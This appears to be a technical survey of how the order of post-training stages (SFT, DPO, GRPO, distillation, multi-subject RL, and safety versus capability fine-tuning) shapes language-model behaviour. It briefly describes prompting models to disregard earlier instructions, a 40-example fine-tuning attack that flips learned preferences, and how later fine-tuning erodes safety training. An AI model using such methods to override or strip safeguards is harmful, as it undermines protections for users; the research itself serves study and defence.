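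Every stage before the last used balanced data and the last used an imbalanced mixture, so swapping DPO and GRPO changed both their order and which method learned from the imbalance. Comparing paths with the same last stage separates the two influences. When GRPO came last, an earlier DPO stage roughly halved average amplification, from 8.9 to 4.4. When DPO came last, an earlier GRPO stage lowered it from 16.5 to 12.9, but hardly at all for Llama. Most of the difference between the two orders therefore comes from the method used last, and a smaller part from what the earlier stage did to the model.

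Some of the distillation experiments needed models with similar agreement scores. Bringing Llama to about 0.75 agreement with Democrats took final-stage data with 60 percent Democratic answers when DPO followed GRPO, and 80 percent when GRPO followed DPO.

### Why GRPO learns less after DPO

The proposed explanation is that GRPO learns only from differences between sampled answers, and DPO removes many of those differences.

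The researchers measured the models' confidence on a scale from 0 (every option equally likely) to 1 (all the probability on one option). After training on balanced data, average confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone and about 0.7 with SFT followed by DPO. On a two-option question, a confidence of 0.25 means probabilities of roughly 79 and 21 percent, and 0.7 means roughly 95 and 5. GRPO sampled at a setting that sharpens these to about 86 and 14 percent, and 98.5 and 1.5. All eight samples would then agree about 31 percent of the time in the less confident model and 89 percent of the time in the more confident one. Because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the samples agree, after DPO it would learn nothing from nearly nine in ten of these prompts.

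DPO uses pairs from the dataset, so it does not depend on the model producing varied outputs, and the model can learn as much from it after GRPO as before. This fits the results for Llama and OLMo but not for Qwen3, where adding DPO before GRPO raised amplification from 2.1 to 5.6 instead of lowering it. The researchers offer the mechanism only as a possible explanation and did not test it, for example by making the model less confident before GRPO.

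Three other results limit the finding. When the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, amplification largely disappeared, and the two paths ending in DPO scored below zero. The ranking of the paths can also change when the score uses the probability of every option instead of only the most likely one. Most seriously, reversing the order of the options usually reversed the direction of the change in the model's agreement with its training data. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers as much as certain opinions. The comparison between orders still shows how DPO and GRPO interact, but it is weaker evidence about values.

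### Removing a preference that is already there

The researchers also tested which later stages can undo an earlier one. They trained eleven SFT models on the party questions, one for each mixture, and the models' Democratic agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. For each model, they then ran the five paths, using two SFT stages for the SFT path. Every stage but the last kept the model's original mixture, and in the last stage they tried all eleven.

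The table shows what happened to Llama when every earlier stage had used only Republican answers.

| Earlier stages | Last stage | Share of Democratic answers in the last stage needed to end the Republican preference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 50% |
| SFT | DPO | 70% |
| SFT, GRPO | DPO | 70% |
| SFT | GRPO | None was enough |
| SFT, DPO | GRPO | None was enough |

A final GRPO stage left the model Republican even when every reward went to the Democratic answer. The reason is probably an extreme form of the one given above. A model that always gives the Republican answer never samples a Democratic one, so it never earns a reward that could change its behaviour. DPO avoids this problem because it shows the model both answers.

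Only a second SFT stage reliably removed an existing preference. In all three families, it restored equal agreement in all eleven starting models at a mixture between 40 and 60 percent, whatever their earlier preference. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO often failed to do so. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen3 models and 8 of the OLMo models never reached equal agreement at any mixture. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. The better order therefore depends on the model family, and the difference is large only for OLMo.

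SFT may have succeeded as much because of its learning rate as because of the method. Its rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. The comparison between DPO and GRPO is fairer because they had the same rate. The removal test used only the party questions, and the researchers scored it only on questions that the training data covered.

Together, the two tests make the DPO-then-GRPO path harder to recommend than its low amplification suggests. A final stage that responds weakly to its data exaggerates a lopsided mixture less, but it also corrects an existing bias less. Which matters more depends on whether the developer trusts the earlier stages.

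### Equal scores with different histories

The researchers tested whether models that reach the same agreement score in different ways respond alike to pressure. They measured the flip rate, the share of a model's answers that switched from the group it favoured to the opposing group. One kind of pressure was prompting the model to disregard earlier instructions and give the opposing answer.

Llama models that ended with a Democratic preference after two stages flipped 39 percent of these answers if they were neutral after SFT, 14 percent if they were Democratic, and 2 percent if they were Republican. A clear preference after the first stage, in either direction, made the model less easily swayed by a later prompt.

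The pattern was different when the pressure came from more training, which easily reversed a preference that later stages had imposed against the first one. The researchers fine-tuned the models on just 40 examples of the opposing group's answers to questions not in the test. Among models trained in three stages, those that were Democratic throughout flipped 28 percent of their answers, while those that started Republican and ended Democratic flipped 83 percent. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3 and OLMo.

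This is direct evidence of path dependence, because these models looked equal on the agreement score alone. But their last-stage training data also differed, and some groups were small, with only eight two-stage models going from Republican to Democratic. It isn't certain that the first stage alone explains the difference.

### What to do before reinforcement learning

In most pipelines, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) prepares the model for reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether on-policy distillation prepares it better than SFT does.

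The main student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In one arm, the student trained on one verified teacher solution to each mathematics problem. In the other, it wrote its own solutions to the same problems and trained on them using the teacher's probabilities. Models saved at several points in each arm then went through the same GRPO stage on about 17,000 other mathematics problems. The score is the average accuracy on six mathematics tests and one science test.

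| Student | Distillation, then RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 38.5–43.1% | 33.4–36.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 26.7–27.5% | 23.1–25.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 20.1–21.5% | 18.7–19.6% |

The ranges cover the different points at which the researchers switched from preparation to reinforcement learning. Every model prepared by distillation finished with a higher score than every model prepared by SFT. The largest student was about equally accurate after either kind of preparation, with SFT slightly ahead, so the final difference came from how much it gained during GRPO. The smaller students already scored higher after distillation than after SFT, so their results are less informative about the reinforcement learning stage.

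A loss of variety may explain the DPO result, but it does not explain this one. The two arms overlapped in how random their outputs were at the start of reinforcement learning, and some SFT models with more random outputs still finished lower. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest instead that distillation trains the student on the kind of text it will write during reinforcement learning, while SFT trains it on the teacher's text, but they did not test this. They also cite a study of vision-language models in which distillation kept more randomness than SFT but did not lead to a better final model.

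The timing of the switch from distillation to reinforcement learning also mattered. The student distilled for 50 steps had the highest accuracy both before and after reinforcement learning, finishing at 43.1 percent. Students distilled for longer became more similar to the teacher but less accurate, and finished between 38.5 and 40.8 percent.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the runs at different switching points are not repeats with different seeds. The student also wrote four solutions to each problem in distillation, while SFT supplied one, so the two arms did not do equal amounts of training on each question. The experiment changes the method of the first stage, not the order of a fixed set of stages, so it is evidence about what should come before reinforcement learning but not about whether a first stage is needed.

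### The best supervised model may be the wrong one to continue

Teams often choose the SFT model with the highest test score and pass it to the next stage of training. To see whether this choice is sound, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion weights and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

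One cause was repeating the SFT data. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's SFT score kept rising through four passes over the data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Eight passes gave a higher score than two after SFT, but a visibly lower one after reinforcement learning. Similarly, training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a lower final score.

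A model that scores higher after SFT can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. In an invented example, model A solves 40 of 100 problems every time and never solves the other 60, while model B has a 30 percent chance on every problem. A scores 40 and B averages 30. But if reinforcement learning samples eight answers to each problem, A's answers to each problem are all right or all wrong, so A learns nothing. B gets both right and wrong answers on about 94 percent of the problems and can learn from those.

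Kang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the chance that at least one of many answers is correct, along with the loss on held-out solutions, which rises when the model starts to memorize its examples. These two measures predicted performance after reinforcement learning much better than the SFT score did, explaining up to 50 percentage points more of the variation. A developer can use them to discard a model that does worse on both measures before starting reinforcement learning.

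These findings also complicate order experiments, because the results of running SFT before reinforcement learning depend on how long SFT lasts. A badly chosen length can make the order look worse than it is. The distillation experiment limited SFT to a single pass over the data. Kang and colleagues found that one pass over all the examples usually gave worse results than two passes over half of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. The SFT arm may therefore have been at a disadvantage, although its accuracy matched that of the distillation arm at the switch to reinforcement learning.

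### Reinforcement learning first

The simplest way to move reinforcement learning earlier is to skip SFT and train the base model directly. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the more passes of SFT Qwen3-4B-Base had, the lower it scored after reinforcement learning, even though SFT alone raised its score well above the base model's. Increasing the number of SFT examples instead of passes did not change the final score. The Mistral model benefited from SFT in both kinds of experiment, so the value of an SFT stage depends on the base model.

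The distillation study provides an independent but rougher indication, using the same Qwen3 base model. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's accuracy from 18.9 to 38.5 percent, while the runs that began with SFT reached only 33.4 to 36.8 percent after their reinforcement learning stage. However, the datasets differed, and the researchers did not run the two approaches as a matched pair.

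They continued training the model that had started with reinforcement learning, this time by distillation from the 14-billion-weight teacher. The student scored 38.5 percent before distillation, 3.6 points below the teacher, and 28.4 percent after it. Distillation had undone about half of what reinforcement learning had added. Distilling the untouched base model for the same number of steps gave 29.2 percent, so the student ended no better than one that had skipped reinforcement learning. Throughout, the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, so the training was succeeding by the measure that distillation optimizes.

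Setting this beside the other experiment gives something close to a reversed pair, with the same student, teacher and two methods:

- Reinforcement learning, then distillation: 28.4 percent.
- Distillation, then reinforcement learning: 38.5 to 43.1 percent.

The gap of at least 10 points is larger than noise could plausibly explain. Part of it may come from the data, since in both orders the earlier stage used one set of mathematics problems and the later stage used another. The stages also differed in length, and the figure for doing reinforcement learning first comes from a single run.

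Reinforcement learning before distillation worked well when the teacher received it. The researchers trained the teacher with GRPO, which raised its accuracy from 42 to about 57 percent, and then distilled it into a fresh student. That student reached 42.2 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for a student distilled from the original teacher. Adding a short SFT stage on the improved teacher's solutions before distillation raised the student's accuracy to 43.8 percent, about as high as the best student that went through distillation and then its own reinforcement learning stage. A description of a pipeline with two models therefore needs to include which model each stage trains as well as the order of the methods.

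Developers have also tried alternating SFT and reinforcement learning, or moving gradually from the first to the second as the tasks become harder. Kang and colleagues call these approaches promising but note that they have not replaced the usual sequence.

### The case for the usual order

The standard order is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. SFT comes first because it gives the model a format and enough competence that some of its sampled answers earn a reward. DPO, which many pipelines leave out, then corrects particular behaviours such as failures to follow precise instructions. Reinforcement learning comes last so that the model can improve beyond the examples it copied.

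Reinforcement learning needs a model with some initial competence, since GRPO can learn almost nothing from a base model that answers "1" to nearly every question. The case for using SFT to provide that competence is weaker. Qwen3-4B-Base evidently had enough competence in mathematics already, and on-policy distillation gave all three students tested a better start than SFT did. The evidence supports a short preparation that ends before the model's answers become too uniform or too closely fitted to its examples. In the distillation study, 75 to 150 steps of SFT were enough to prepare a student for distillation, and further steps added nothing.

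There is much less evidence about where to place DPO. Of the experiments covered here, only the value study swaps DPO and reinforcement learning, and its answers are a single option number. On that narrow task, DPO made the model respond less to the GRPO stage that followed. This is useful if the developer wants to protect behaviour learned through DPO, but harmful if reinforcement learning is supposed to teach something new or correct a mistake. DPO might interfere much less with ordinary reasoning training, because a mathematics solution of several hundred tokens leaves far more room for variety than a choice between two options, but none of these experiments measures that.

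Keeping reinforcement learning last looks better than following it with distillation from a teacher that is hardly better than the student. The case for keeping it last is less clear when the next stage would be SFT. In the value study, a second SFT stage was the best way to change an unwanted preference, but the researchers tested it only directly after SFT. The closest they came to testing SFT after reinforcement learning was the fine-tuning on 40 examples, which they intended as an attack. It changed more than half of the answers in many models whose preference had shifted once during training, and about a quarter in those whose preference had been stable since the first stage.

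## Changing the order of subjects in reinforcement learning

Swapping supervised, preference and reinforcement stages always changes the method along with the order. A developer can avoid this by using RL in every stage, with the same algorithm and learning rate, and changing only the subject.

### Chat and mathematics in both orders

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a base model without SFT, on general chat and mathematics. The chat stage used 7,544 prompts and the mathematics stage 8,523 problems. Each stage made two passes over its data, with eight sampled answers per prompt and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. Another run mixed the two subjects in equal proportion and took the same total number of steps.

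Each score in the table is the average of three tests. One of the chat tests is scored from −100 to 100, so a chat score can be negative.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Chat scores are lower in either order. When chat comes first, forgetting lowers its score by 6.9 points during the mathematics stage. When chat comes second, the model finishes 9.6 points below the chat specialist, a shortfall known as rigidity. Mathematics loses about a point in either order. The average score across the two subjects is 50.7 with chat first and 49.2 with mathematics first, a difference of about 1.5 points.

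Cai and colleagues put the rigidity of mathematics at 1.3 points, but their scores give 0.9, and 1.3 is the amount of mathematics forgotten in the other order. Neither number means much, because the rigidity comes entirely from a difference of five correct answers on one of the three mathematics tests, AIME 2024. That test has only 30 competition problems, which each model answered four times. The mathematics specialist got 18 of those 120 answers right and the chat-first model got 13. On the other two tests, the chat-first model scored slightly higher than the specialist.

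The loss in chat is larger, but most of it comes from AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's. The specialist scored 57.2 on it, the chat-first model 46.8 and the chat-second model 35.4. On the other two chat tests, the chat-second model did as well as the chat-first model or better.

The length of the stages mattered more than their order. Four passes over the chat data followed by two over mathematics gave scores of 61.6 in mathematics and 47.2 in chat, close to those of both specialists. Two more passes over mathematics lowered the chat score to 40.3 and did not improve the mathematics score.

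### The entropy explanation

Cai and colleagues explain the asymmetry by entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. At one position in an answer, where the model gives token $v$ the probability $\pi(v)$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

They average this over all positions. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50 percent, and 0.06 if one has 99 percent and the other 1 percent.

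Entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training, so a model trained on mathematics first had lower entropy during the chat stage than one trained only on chat. This left RL less variety to learn from. A model trained on chat first began mathematics with more varied answers. Cai and colleagues conclude that training should start with subjects that keep the answers varied and move to more structured subjects later.

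The explanation resembles the one for why GRPO learns less after DPO and has the same weakness, because no run changes the entropy while keeping the training history fixed. The extra variety also did not raise the mathematics score above the specialist's.

The advice to put chat first fails on the second model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, which trained on an easier set of mathematics problems.

| Training of Llama | Mathematics | Chat |
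|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 |

Training on mathematics before chat caused no rigidity in chat, but training on it afterwards lowered the model's score by 29 points. The average score across the two subjects is 31.6 with mathematics first and 18.0 with chat first. The order effect is therefore about nine times as large as on Qwen, and in the opposite direction. Cai and colleagues measured entropy during sequential training only on Qwen, so the explanation has not been tested on the model where order mattered most.

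### A third subject

They also gave both Qwen models a third RL stage, which trained them to follow precise instructions such as not using commas. The general score in the last column covers factual knowledge and logic puzzles.

| Training of Qwen | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 24.4 | 36.5 |
| Chat, mathematics, instructions | 59.9 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
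| Mathematics, chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 24.8 | 30.8 |
| Mathematics, chat, instructions | 0.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 35.3 |
| All three mixed | 59.3 | 49.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 |

Two models that had been almost equal after two stages ended 20 points apart on average. When the model trained on mathematics first, its mathematics score fell from 60.0 to 0.9, and it hardly improved at following instructions.

The model probably kept its mathematical ability, because its general score rose during the same stage. A change in the form of its answers would better explain the drop, and something similar happened in the preliminary runs. When the mathematics reward checked only the final answer, the mathematics score was high after the first stage but dropped sharply during the chat stage. When the reward also required the reasoning and the answer to appear in marked sections in a fixed order, the score started lower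 but kept improving through the chat stage. How much a model appears to forget can therefore depend on what the earlier reward checked.

Cai and colleagues tested only two of the six possible orders of three subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports results for all six orders and a mixed run, first with mathematics, science and puzzles, then with logic in place of puzzles. Training on mathematics before science consistently gave better results than the reverse in both sets, so this pattern is less likely to be due to chance than the result of a single swap.

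### Choosing an order from a transfer matrix

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, first measured how training on each subject affected the others and then used the results to choose an order. Their method, SocialRL, trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, to negotiate on a user's behalf in six environments:

- **Deal-or-No-Deal** and **CaSiNo**, in which two players divide a set of items that each values differently
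- **Craigslist** and **Marketplace**, in which a buyer and a seller haggle over a price
- **Job Interview**, in which a worker and a recruiter settle five terms of a contract
- **Calendar**, in which the model schedules a meeting with someone whose preferences oppose the user's

The model receives a reward between 0 and 1 only at the end of each negotiation. In Marketplace, for example, if the seller would accept $200 and the buyer would pay up to $300, a price of $240 gives the buyer a reward of 0.6.

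Hua and colleagues trained one specialist for each environment and tested all six specialists in every environment. In the table, each row is a specialist, each column is a test environment, and each entry is the change from the untrained model's score.

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | **+0.07** | +0.02 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
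| CaSiNo | +0.01 | **+0.03** | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Craigslist | −0.02 | +0.02 | **+0.27** | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.32 |
| Job Interview | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.01 | **+0.12** | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Calendar | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 | **+0.24** | 0.00 |
| Marketplace | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.18 | −0.11 | −0.03 | **+0.66** |

Transfer depends on direction. Training on Job Interview helps Calendar by 0.07, while training on Calendar lowers Job Interview by 0.17.

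Three patterns in this matrix determined the order. Craigslist and Marketplace help each other most, so they went next to each other, with Craigslist first because it gives more transfer than it receives. Training on Calendar hurts performance on Craigslist and Job Interview, so Calendar went first, before the model had learned those skills. Training on several other environments hurts performance on Job Interview, so it went last, when no later training could overwrite it. The final order was Calendar, CaSiNo, Deal-or-No-Deal, Craigslist, Marketplace, Job Interview.

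Hua and colleagues compared this order with a random one (Craigslist, Job Interview, Deal-or-No-Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar, Marketplace) and one designed to be bad (Job Interview, Marketplace, Craigslist, Deal-or-No-Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar). They call such a sequence of RL stages a cascade, as do the developers of Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade models. All three cascades had the same training budget and started from the same checkpoint, a model already trained with SFT on Craigslist negotiations.

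| Environment | Specialist | Chosen order | Random order | Bad order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.656 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| CaSiNo | 0.503 | 0.482 | 0.465 | 0.443 |
| Craigslist | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.497 |
| Job Interview | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.471 |
| Calendar | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.541 | 0.641 |
| Marketplace | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.783 | 0.698 |
| Average | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.562 |

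The paper's table lists 0.578 for the random order, but its text gives 0.584, which is close to the average of the six scores.

The results for Job Interview matched the matrix's prediction. The model kept about half of the specialist's gain when Job Interview came last, and ended at the untrained model's score of about 0.48 when it came first or second.

Calendar accounts for most of the advantage of the chosen order. It ended at 0.742, far above its specialist, although it was the first environment in the cascade. On the small validation set that Hua and colleagues used during training, it scored 0.621 after its own stage, 0.733 after CaSiNo and 0.758 after Deal-or-No-Deal, then fell to 0.692 by the end. The matrix also shows positive transfer to Calendar from both allocation games. A plausible reason is that training on them teaches the model to hold out after a rejection, and the untrained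 model's weakness in Calendar is that it accepts whatever slot the other side proposes.

However, later training does not explain the whole gain. The Calendar specialist started from the untrained model, which scored 0.301 on Calendar, while the cascade started from the Craigslist checkpoint, which already scored 0.375. In the bad order, Calendar came last, with no training after it, and its score still reached 0.641.

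Without Calendar, the averages for the other five environments are 0.604 for the chosen order, 0.593 for the random one and 0.546 for the bad one. The bad order is still clearly worse, but the chosen and random orders are nearly equal. The specialists average 0.635 on these five environments, so the cascade beats them overall only because of Calendar.

The matrix is a rough guide. Adding up the effects of every later environment on every earlier one gives +0.32 for the chosen order, −0.33 for the random order and −0.20 for the bad order. These sums identify the best order but rank the other two wrongly, because the matrix measures effects starting from the untrained model. In the matrix, training on Craigslist raises Marketplace by 0.32, which cannot happen again once the model has trained on Marketplace. The matrix also doesn't show damage to skills that the untrained model lacks. CaSiNo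 training lowers Craigslist by only 0.01 in the matrix, but in the cascade, where the model was already good at Craigslist, the validation score fell from 0.614 to 0.517 during the CaSiNo stage.

Checkpoint selection also limited forgetting in all three orders. Every 20 steps, Hua and colleagues tested the model on all the environments in the cascade so far, and they started the next stage from the checkpoint with the best average. The order effect could therefore be larger in a pipeline that continues from each stage's last checkpoint. Building the matrix also requires six separate RL runs before the cascade begins.

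### Order effects against chance

Neither of these studies repeated a training sequence with a new random seed, so the size of the gaps has to be judged indirectly.

| Comparison | Gap between orders | Variation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chat and mathematics | 1.5 points, chat first better | None |
| Llama, chat and mathematics | 13.6 points, mathematics first better | None |
| Qwen, with instructions as the third subject | 20.1 points, chat first better | None |
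| SocialRL, chosen against random order | 0.043 | 0.004 and 0.008, from retesting |
| SocialRL, chosen against bad order | 0.065 | 0.004 and 0.010, from retesting |

The best available comparison is the study of survey opinions, where order gaps of 11.5 and 17 points were well outside the variation between seeds but a gap of 4 points was not. The comparison is loose because the measures differ, but it suggests that the 1.5-point gap on Qwen is no evidence of an order effect, while the gaps of 13.6 and 20.1 points are probably real. However, both larger gaps involve a near-total collapse on one subject, which can happen in one run and not in the next.

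The SocialRL gaps are five to sixteen times the reported standard deviations, but those standard deviations come from retesting the same finished model. The variation between training runs in the same order could be much larger. The experiment tried only 3 of the 720 possible orders, with one run each, so it is reasonable evidence that a bad order hurts performance but weak evidence that this way of choosing an order beats picking one at random.

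### Four subjects in a fixed order

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on four subjects in sequence: mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, customer service for an online shop, and instruction following. They used RL alone for mathematics and instruction following. For search and customer service, they first used SFT to teach the model how to call the tools, then RL.

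| After training on | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| That subject alone | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

Search accuracy fell from 45.2 to 14.6 during customer service training, almost back to the base model's level, and mathematics accuracy also fell. Instruction training then raised search accuracy to 33.5 without any search data. Some of that recovery is ordinary transfer, since instruction training alone raises the base model to 26.4 on the search test. The model scored 7 points higher than that, which suggests it had kept part of its search skill.

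Rigidity was small by comparison, at 4.7 points for search, 1.4 for instructions and none for customer service, so the main problem in this sequence was losing old skills.

The experiment tested only one order. Wang and colleagues chose it because developers usually introduce skills according to their prerequisites, and they list the untested orders as a limitation. They argue that training order is not the only cause of conflict between subjects, because specialists trained separately from the base model also help some subjects and harm others. This shows that subjects interfere with one another, but not whether search performance would have been better if search had come after customer service.

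### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Several researchers have argued that RL forgets less than SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two on language models and robotic models and found that, at similar performance on the new task, RL preserved earlier abilities significantly better. They trace forgetting to how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model $\pi'$ and the starting model $\pi$:

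$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi'(y)\log\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style 30 percent of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 10 percent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Of all the models that are always right, the one closest to the original keeps the two styles in the same proportion, 75 to 25, and has a divergence of 0.92 from it. If the SFT examples all use the unfamiliar style, a model that fully learns them has a divergence of 2.30. Both models are perfect on the new task, but the second no longer answers in its usual style. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL tends towards the closest solution because it reinforces answers the model already gives, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from the original model.

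SFT and RL minimize the divergence between the model and its target in opposite directions. SFT's direction favours covering every kind of answer in the target, while RL's favours concentrating on a few. This suggests that RL should forget more, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found in its experiments that RL forgot less. In a simplified model that used bell curves in place of language models, the result depended on the starting point. SFT could forget less when the initial curve had a single peak, but RL was more robust when there were several peaks, which is arguably closer to a language model.

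The sequential experiments show that forgetting under RL can still be severe. Llama lost 29 points of chat during a mathematics stage, and the negotiating model lost everything it had gained in Job Interview when that stage came early. These results do not contradict the claim that RL forgets less than SFT, because none of the experiments trained the same subjects in the same order by SFT. A rough comparison with Dong and colleagues' supervised runs favours RL, though the models, data and learning rates all differed. Their smallest model lost 11 to 23 of its 49 points in mathematics after training on conversation or code, whereas Qwen lost 1.3 of its 61 points after RL on chat.

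ACLArena is more informative, since it used both methods in one sequence. The instruction stage used only RL and lowered only the customer service score, by 4.4 points, while the mathematics and search scores improved. The two drops of more than 15 points came during the customer service training, which began with SFT. Wang and colleagues also found that SFT stages changed the weights three to seven times as much as RL stages did.

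Their token-level test separates the methods further. They took solutions written by the mathematics-trained model and checked, at each position, whether later checkpoints still ranked the same token highest. At the 5 percent of positions where the original model had been least certain, agreement on the competition problems changed as follows:

- after the search SFT stage, 73.8 percent, and after the RL stage that followed, 73.8 percent
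- after the customer service SFT stage, 67.2 percent, and after the RL stage that followed, 67.2 percent
- after the RL stage on instructions, 66.8 percent

Nearly all of the change happened during SFT, which is good evidence that SFT did most of the rewriting. But the evidence concerns mathematical text, and the published scores do not show how much search accuracy remained between the SFT and RL stages of customer service. The subjects also differed between the stages.

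If RL moves the model only a short way from where it started, it should overwrite less of an earlier subject but also learn less of a new one when the starting point is poor. The opinion experiments showed an extreme case, in which a final GRPO stage could not change a preference the model already held. Chat on Qwen is a milder example, since the model forgot 6.9 points when chat came first but fell 9.6 points short when it came second. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task, so their comparison doesn't show whether RL learns less of it.

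## Safety training before or after capability training

Safety training teaches a model to avoid harmful output, for example by refusing dangerous requests or not relying on stereotypes. A model can forget this training as it can any other, and anyone who fine-tunes a released model on mathematics or customer records is adding capability training after safety training. Two studies tested both orders, one with question-answering tasks and one with simulated tools, and their results differ on whether the model stays safe when safety training comes first.

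### Bias and toxicity tasks in both orders

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on pairs of tasks, each pair in both orders. They avoided the chat version because its refusals could have interfered with the measurements. The capability tasks were:

- **ARC**, school science questions with four options
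- **CQA**, common-sense questions with five options
- **CQA2**, common-sense statements to label yes or no

The safety tasks were:

- **ToxiGenQA**, statements about 13 demographic groups to label toxic or not toxic
- **BBQ**, three-option questions that invite a stereotyped answer, where half of the training examples lack the information needed to answer and the correct option is one such as "can't answer"
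- **SaFeRDialogues**, conversations in which someone objects to an unsafe remark and the model should respond gracefully, with a classifier judging whether its replies are toxic

Every stage used supervised fine-tuning for 100 steps at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, and each result is an average over three random seeds. Each task had about 2,240 training examples, except SaFeRDialogues, which had 6,306 according to the dataset summary. The table shows how many points each task lost when it came first, and how much higher the average of the two final scores was with safety last.

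| Capability task | Safety task | Loss of capability task | Loss of safety task | Advantage of safety last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 | 20.8 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| CQA | ToxiGenQA | −0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| CQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 | 14.3 |
| CQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CQA2 | ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 | 14.6 |
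| CQA2 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| CQA2 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, an average of 17.9 points against 3.8 for the capability task. Training safety last also gave the higher final average in every pair. Safety tasks scored almost as well after a capability task as when trained alone, so rigidity hardly offset the difference in forgetting.

This pattern has exceptions. CQA, a capability task, lost 17 points after training on BBQ. SaFeRDialogues, a safety task, never lost more than 4.4 points, which Ung and colleagues attribute to its free-form answers and to the classifier that scores them.

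Counting points also exaggerates the difference for CQA2. A model trained only on CQA2 scores about 61 percent, just 11 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing between yes and no. Training on BBQ afterward removed two-thirds of that margin. When BBQ came first, training on CQA2 lowered its score from 98 percent to 84.5, a loss of about a fifth of its margin over guessing. By this measure, the model forgot more of the capability task in that pair, though it still forgot more of the safety task in the other eight.

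The largest losses came when the two tasks had similar answer formats. BBQ scores fell sharply after training on ARC and CQA, which also use lettered options, and ToxiGenQA scores fell sharply after CQA2, which also has two labels. Losses in the other three pairs were between 4 and 14 points. BBQ may have suffered because ARC and CQA questions always have a correct answer among the options, so the model stops choosing "can't answer". If half of the test questions lack the needed information, a model that never chose that option would score about 50 percent at best. The actual scores were 54.6 after ARC and 51.2 after CQA. Ung and colleagues report that the model generally did well on BBQ questions that contain the answer and much worse on the others. The model may therefore have lost a habit of withholding judgment rather than any knowledge about stereotypes.

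### Which groups lose protection

An average can hide the fact that a model forgets more about some groups of people than others. Ung and colleagues define the biased forgetting of task $A$ for group $g$ as

$$\text{BiasedForgetting}_{A,g}=\text{Forgetting}_{A,g}-\text{Forgetting}_{A}$$

The first term is the loss of accuracy on examples about group $g$, and the second is the loss of accuracy on the whole task. The largest value was 10.1 points, for ToxiGenQA followed by CQA2. Average accuracy fell 38 points in that sequence, so accuracy for the worst-affected group fell about 48.

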